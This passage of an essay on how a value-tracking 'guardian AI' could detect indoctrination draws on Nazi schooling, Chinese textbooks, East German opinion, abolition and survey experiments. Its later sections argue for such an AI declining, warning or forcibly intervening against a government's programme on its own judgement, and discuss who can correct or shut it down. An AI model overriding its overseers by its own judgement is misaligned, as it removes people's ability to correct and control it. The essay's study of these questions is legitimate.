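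Timing is a bigger obstacle than numbers. In 1938 everyone who had received all their schooling under the Nazis was still a child, so a comparison with adults could not have separated the effects of schooling from those of youth. An AI with an earlier record could have compared fifteen-year-olds in 1938 with those in 1925. China introduced new textbooks in stages, which makes the comparison easier because students of nearly the same age used different books.

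Monitoring of this kind can detect that schooling changed people's views, but not whether the change was wrong. The formula is the same whatever view the two shares measure. If 3.6% of older people and 9.4% of recent pupils thought slavery should end, the AI would need the same 280 people per group and would raise the same alarm. An AI that ignored every view it could trace to a school would therefore also reject the results of good teaching, so monitoring is useful mainly for deciding where to apply the other safeguards.

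### Asking people in private

Under a dictatorship, preference falsification makes public answers an unreliable guide to people's values. *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), by Timur Kuran, the economist who coined the term, argues that it explains why some revolutions surprise everyone. People hide their dislike of the government while the opposition looks weak, so a slight increase in visible opposition can bring down a government that seemed secure. *Private Truths and Public Lies*, Living Economics' summary of his ideas, explains this with thresholds, where each person speaks out once a certain number of others have.

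Suppose ten people privately oppose the government, and their thresholds for speaking out are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first person speaks out alone, and nobody joins because everyone else needs at least two others to go first. Now suppose one of the people with a threshold of 2 becomes slightly braver and needs only one. That person joins the first, the two of them are enough for a third, and so on until all ten have spoken out. A tracker that followed public opinion would conclude that nine people had changed their values, when the only change was that one person had become slightly less afraid.

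A list experiment is one way of measuring private opinion. Interviewers divide 1,000 people at random into two groups of 500. They show one group four harmless statements, such as "I drink tea most days", and ask only how many are true of them. The other group sees the same four and a sensitive one, such as "I support the government". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.7, then

support = 2.7 − 2.1 = 0.6, or 60%

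If 90% of people say they support the government when asked directly, about 30% of the population are apparently hiding their real view. Even the interviewer can't tell who they are, unless someone agrees with all the statements or none. This matters for a guardian AI because people might fear it as much as they fear the police.

*Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* reports that more than 90% of respondents in China supported the Communist Party (CCP) when asked directly, but only 50–70% did in list experiments. The researchers consider even those figures an upper bound. The paper also cites a review of 21 studies by Blair, Coppock and Moor, which found that people overstate their support for authoritarian governments by 14 percentage points. Frye and colleagues found a smaller gap in Russia, where support for Vladimir Putin was 87% when people were asked directly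 and roughly 80% in list experiments.

The gap varies a great deal, even within China. *Making the List* compares a face-to-face survey, in which the list method found 4 points more distrust of the central government than direct questioning did, with two online studies, in which it found 25 and 28 points more distrust of or lack of confidence in national leaders or the central government. A list experiment among Beijing students found almost no gap, with 69.7% not completely trusting the central government according to the list and 68.9% admitting it directly. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in fear between groups. Because the gap varies so much, an AI shouldn't apply one standard correction to every survey.

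Lists are also imprecise. In the example, if the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 17,000 people, compared with about 1,000 for a direct question. A list experiment could therefore easily miss a view held by only 4% or 10% of people, such as committed antisemitism.

Private measurement would have been most valuable in Germany between 1933 and 1945, when it could have stopped a tracker from mistaking fear for consent. But it doesn't detect indoctrination that has worked. In the Chinese list experiments, people with a college education were 10 to 20 points more supportive of the party than those who had completed only early middle school. Other factors, such as better jobs, could explain this, but it fits the idea that more schooling had made more people sincere supporters.

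The method also rejects some changes in values that it should accept. After 1945, antisemitism became unacceptable in public before many Germans had given it up in private. An AI that followed only private answers would have adopted the new standard later than one that followed public statements.

### Trials of rival information

To find out whether people's views depend on censorship, an AI could give a random sample of them access to the other side and see what changes. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, did this with students at two universities in Beijing. They recruited 1,807 students in November 2015, set aside 331 who already paid for software to get around the censorship, and divided the rest at random:

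| Group | Students |
|---|---|
| No access, no encouragement | 185 |
| Encouragement only | 328 |
| Free access only | 313 |
| Free access and encouragement | 650 |

Access meant 18 months' use of software that unblocked foreign websites and normally cost $25 a month. Encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, students received newsletters about foreign news outlets. For the next two, they received quizzes whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. They earned $2.50 for each of four correct answers.

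Access alone had almost no effect. Only 55% of the students who received just the software activated it, while 86% of those who won a free subscription to a video service activated that within a week. Even among active users of the software, fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news. Fear doesn't seem to be the main reason. Chen and Yang had told the students that the software logged their activity, but most users still visited pornographic sites, and small payments got many of them to read the news.

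The newsletters had no visible effect on reading either, but the quizzes raised the time that students with working software spent on the *New York Times* site to 5.6 minutes a week. After the payments stopped, students given both access and encouragement still read it for about 3.4 minutes a week more than those given access alone. About 23% of the group given both paid to renew their access at the end of the study.

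Reading the news changed their views. The median student who received both moved from the 47th to the 55th percentile on a combined measure of knowledge, beliefs, attitudes and plans. Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary of the study, reports that they trusted the government 21.3% less than students without exposure did. They were no more likely to protest. Some of what they learned reached their roommates. Students who lived with an informed reader were 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about a censored event correctly.

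A tracker cannot assume that a value has withstood criticism just because the criticism was available. It has to check whether anyone read it. For example, if students' trust in officials came mainly from their textbooks, a trial that encouraged them to read criticism of those officials might show how much of that trust depends on not hearing the other side.

The method has weaknesses. About 24% of the students had dropped out by the final survey, though at similar rates in every group, and students at elite universities are not typical of the Chinese population. More importantly, someone has to choose the rival material, and an AI that pays people to read one newspaper may be replacing the government's propaganda with its own selection. It could reduce this problem by letting several opposing groups choose the readings, and by also having people who already hold the rival view read the best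 case for the official one.

Abolition would probably have passed such a trial, since its supporters had heard the slave owners' arguments for years. The trial would therefore do little to hinder reformers. It would miss some of the damage from Nazi schooling, because a few minutes of reading a week may not undo thousands of hours of lessons. It could also have put the participants in danger. Germany made listening to foreign radio a crime in 1939, so an AI that recruited people to do it would have been asking them to risk prison.

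### Waiting for a second generation to confirm

A tracker could refuse to act on a new value until people had held it for a long time and a generation that had not experienced the original campaign had confirmed it. The East German studies suggest that a delay of five or ten years would be too short, because it would only have confirmed what people had learned under the old system. Twenty-seven years after reunification, East and West Germans still disagreed about the welfare state, and most of the recent narrowing of that gap had come from new people entering the survey.

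If one adult in sixty is replaced each year, as assumed earlier, about 8% of adults are replaced in five years and 45% in 27 years, and replacing most of them takes more than 30 years. A 30-year delay beginning in 1933 would have ended in 1963, long after the Nazi regime fell. But one beginning with East Germany's founding in 1949 would have ended in 1979, with the same party in power and a generation of adults who had never known another system. A delay is therefore useful only if it excludes time when people cannot hear rival views.

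Even then, the second generation is not fully independent. If German parents passed on their prejudice, as the echo effect that Voigtländer and Voth found suggests, an AI that asked their children for confirmation would have received answers partly shaped by what the parents' teachers had taught.

The delay would have been terrible for enslaved people. The act that Parliament passed in 1833 applied to roughly 800,000 of them. If a guardian AI had insisted on another 27 years of confirmation, and the number had stayed the same, they would have spent

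800,000 × 27 = 21.6 million

more years in slavery between them. Many of those alive in 1833 would have died before the AI was satisfied.

A better rule is to delay changes that remove someone's protection but not those that extend it. Under this rule, an AI would wait decades before helping to take away a minority's citizenship, but could help to free people at once. The rule works well in both cases only because it relies on a judgement about what counts as protection. Slave owners, for example, would have said that abolition removed their protection against theft.

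### Limits that no shift in opinion can move

Because delay depends on such judgements anyway, designers could write the most important ones into the AI. For example, they could forbid it from helping to take away anyone's equal legal rights. The rule would apply whether opposition to equal rights for Jews stood at 21.5%, as it did in the 1996 and 2006 surveys, or at 90%. West Germany's 1949 constitution similarly bars any amendment that would abandon its guarantee of human dignity.

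This limit is the only safeguard against persecution that works however successful the propaganda has been. It has to protect people regardless of their legal status, because a limit that protected only "citizens" would have failed German Jews after 1935. It also does nothing about hatred that stays within the law.

One objection is that somebody must choose the limits, and slave owners would have chosen limits that protected the ownership of people. Letting later generations add rights but never remove them would not solve this, because a slave state could add a right to own slaves that no later majority could repeal.

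This objection is correct, but it applies to every tracker. An AI with no fixed limits still follows somebody's decision that a large enough majority may do anything to everyone else. A shorter list of fixed limits can block fewer future reforms but also prevent fewer wrongs.

### Weighing reasons and negotiating norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI systems shouldn't follow preferences. They propose that each system instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those standards negotiate them. They also point out that an AI which adds up people's preferences gives people an incentive to misreport them.

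An AI that managed the German railways might then have followed standards that passengers, staff and the public had agreed on in the 1920s, including a rule against transporting people by force. A later poll could not have changed that rule by itself. Anyone who wanted to change it would have had to give reasons to the people it protected, and an AI that weighed reasons could have detected when a demand for deportations was based on lies.

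Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want many AI systems with different standards instead of one powerful system serving all of humanity, so they would presumably reject a guardian AI. Their alternative would be harder to subvert, because propagandists would have to capture many systems instead of one. But after 1933 the Nazis took over the trade unions, the press and the youth clubs one after another, and they could have done the same to the bodies that negotiated each AI's standards.

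The proposal is a philosophical argument, and no experiment shows how well such negotiations would work under a dictatorship. How often it would wrongly reject a change in values depends on who takes part. If slave owners had taken part and agreement had to be unanimous, they could have blocked abolition indefinitely. The standards might also never have included emancipation if enslaved people had been excluded.

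### Limiting the AI's influence and keeping it correctable

The remaining safeguard protects people from the tracker itself. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing how people's preferences develop with the AI and how they would develop under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. If dₜ is the distance between the two at step t, the AI must satisfy

dₜ ≤ δ at every step, and d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T ≤ B

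where δ is the largest distance allowed at any one time and B is a budget for the whole period. This would stop an AI from converting a population to values that are easier to satisfy, or from teaching a government's ideology more effectively than a human teacher could.

Lasting changes use up more of the budget than temporary ones. Suppose the AI corrects a false belief and permanently moves average opinion by 0.1 points. That uses 0.1 of the budget every year, so a budget of 1 runs out after ten years even if the AI does nothing else. A lie that people soon forget would use much less. Kanwal and Tran leave the size of the budget open, and a designer might want to exempt accurate information.

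Kanwal and Tran have a separate rule for factual errors, which doesn't cover moral disagreements. The AI must not make people's factual errors worse, and it may help reduce them where the evidence is reliable. In 1936 this rule would have allowed an AI to correct what schoolbooks said about Jews, although the budget might have limited how much this helped. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is insufficient where people's preferences already involve discrimination or violence. When the AI is unsure what people want, they say it should keep people's options open, which is a good reason for it not to help with anything irreversible.

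People also need to be able to correct an AI's mistakes. An AI that wrongly resisted abolition would do far less damage if Parliament could overrule it. But in 1936 the people with the authority to correct a German AI would have been Nazi officials, and they would have described its resistance as the fault to correct.

Separating the power to stop the AI from the power to redirect it could reduce this risk. Several independent bodies could each be able to switch the AI off, while changing its goals would require all of them to agree. A dictatorship that captured one body could then switch off the AI and so remove its protection, but could not turn it against the dictatorship's victims. Reforms that required new goals for the AI would also take longer, and a regime that captured every body could still change the AI's goals.

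### The charge of paternalism

Someone might object that an AI with these safeguards would be paternalistic. An AI that tells adults "you only think that because of your schooling" seems to be overriding their choices for their own good.

The charge fails in the cases that matter most. An AI that refuses to help persecute Jews is protecting the Jews, and doesn't have to claim to know what is good for the persecutors. People are generally free to make their own mistakes, but this freedom doesn't include a right to somebody else's help in harming others.

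It is much stronger where nobody else's rights are at stake. If East Germans want the state to pay for old-age care, an AI that discounted their views because of the GDR would be refusing to serve them as they are. Their reasons may include habit and what they were once taught, as everyone's do. In such cases a tracker should tell people who are interested what it knows about where their views came from, and then follow what they decide.

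Kanwal and Tran note that doctors distinguish a patient's free decision from one made under coercion. This precedent and anti-smoking campaigns support limited intervention. But Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed political dissidents as mentally ill, and a government could use an AI that declares people indoctrinated in the same way. The safeguards should therefore apply only to the AI's evidence about a whole population, never to an individual's standing. Someone with ugly views would keep the right to vote, speak and receive ordinary help, but could not use the AI against other people.

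That answer is harder to accept for a guardian AI than for a weaker one. If the AI runs most of the economy, it may be able to stop a policy just by refusing to help, whatever the voters want.

### Declining, warning and intervening

How much evidence an AI needs should depend on what it intends to do. Suppose that resisting does an amount of good G if the AI is right about the programme and an amount of harm C if it is wrong. It should resist only if the probability that it is right exceeds

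C / (C + G)

Wrongly declining to help often does little harm, because people can do the work themselves or persuade the AI later. If that harm is a quarter of the good done by rightly declining, the AI should decline whenever it is more than 20% confident that the policy is wrong. Forcibly stopping a policy that turns out to be a justified reform could do much more harm. If that harm is nine times the good done by stopping a bad policy, the AI needs to be more than 90% confident. These numbers are invented, but it seems right that forcibly stopping a policy should require more confidence than declining to help.

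When the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants in April 1933, the natural response for an AI would have been to refuse to draw up the lists of whom to dismiss. It could have done so without any theory of indoctrination. However, the regime had plenty of clerks, so a refusal might only have delayed the dismissals.

Warning goes further because the AI tells the public what it has found. In 1936 it could have published the errors in school textbooks and explained which views it no longer trusted as evidence of what Germans valued. Chen and Yang's newsletter experiment suggests that a warning alone may do little, because students who learned that domestic media left things out did not go looking for what was missing. In an American Economic Association article about the experiment, Yang said, "We need to tell people where to look." Even that may not be enough unless people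 have some reason to keep reading. But the more effective an AI makes its warnings, the more they resemble a campaign of its own, so they need the limits on influence.

Intervening means acting against the programme, for example by stopping a deportation train or hiding people from the police. A mistake could be disastrous, and an AI that intervenes regularly is governing the country. An AI should therefore intervene only when a violation of the fixed limits is under way or about to happen. An AI that intervened against every doubtful textbook would have stopped China's lessons on the environment along with those on one-party rule.

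Carroll and colleagues are cautiously hopeful about compromises of this kind. People help friends whose wishes change, even though they have no complete theory of which wishes count, and AI systems might learn to make similarly acceptable trade-offs. The comparison fits a personal assistant better than a guardian AI, because a friend who gets it wrong can't use the railways or the police to enforce the mistake.

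### Which combination does best

The table assumes that an AI should resist the results of Nazi schooling, discount the trust in officials that Chinese textbooks produced, mostly accept East Germans' support for the welfare state, and follow abolition.

| Safeguard | Nazi schooling | Chinese lessons on trust | East German views on welfare | Abolition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier record | Flags the change | Flags the change | Shows that part of the gap is older | Flags it too |
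| Monitoring by exposure | Flags it, given an earlier record | Flags it within a few years | Flags a gap but can't separate teaching from experience | Flags it only if it spreads through schools |
| Private measurement | Exposes fear, misses sincere hatred | Misses sincere trust | Little effect | Little effect |
| Trials of rival information | Catches part of it, at some risk to participants | Probably catches part of it | Accepts what survives | Follows it |
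| A delay of about 30 years | Outlasts the regime | Postpones acceptance | Postpones acceptance | Leaves people enslaved for another generation |
| Fixed equal rights | Blocks persecution, not prejudice | No effect | No effect | Supports it only if enslaved people count |
| Reasons and negotiated norms | Resists if Jews keep their seat | Discounts it if critics have a seat | Accepts it | Depends on who has a seat |
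| Limits on influence, and correction | The AI can't spread the teaching, but the regime may control it | The same | No effect | Lets people overrule a mistaken AI |

The best combination of safeguards starts with a short list of fixed rights for everyone, because nothing else stops persecution once propaganda has succeeded. The AI would use earlier records and monitoring to find suspicious changes in people's values, then test those changes by questioning people privately and giving them competing information. It would wait decades before helping to reduce anyone's protection, but not before acting on other changes. No single body could give it new goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' negotiated standards could govern its ordinary work, where mistakes are easier to undo.

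An AI with this combination would have refused to take part in the Nazi persecution and would have let East Germans keep their welfare state. It does less well in China. If a government controls the schools for generations, forbids trials of rival information and threatens none of the listed rights, the AI may know that it can't trust people's answers but have no better evidence of what they value. It could give those answers less weight, but it still wouldn't know what to do instead.

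The combination also fails people its designers overlooked. If English merchants had built the AI in 1780 and left enslaved Africans off the list, it would have carefully measured its customers' opinions, waited decades before reducing the protection of their property in slaves, and returned anyone who escaped slavery.
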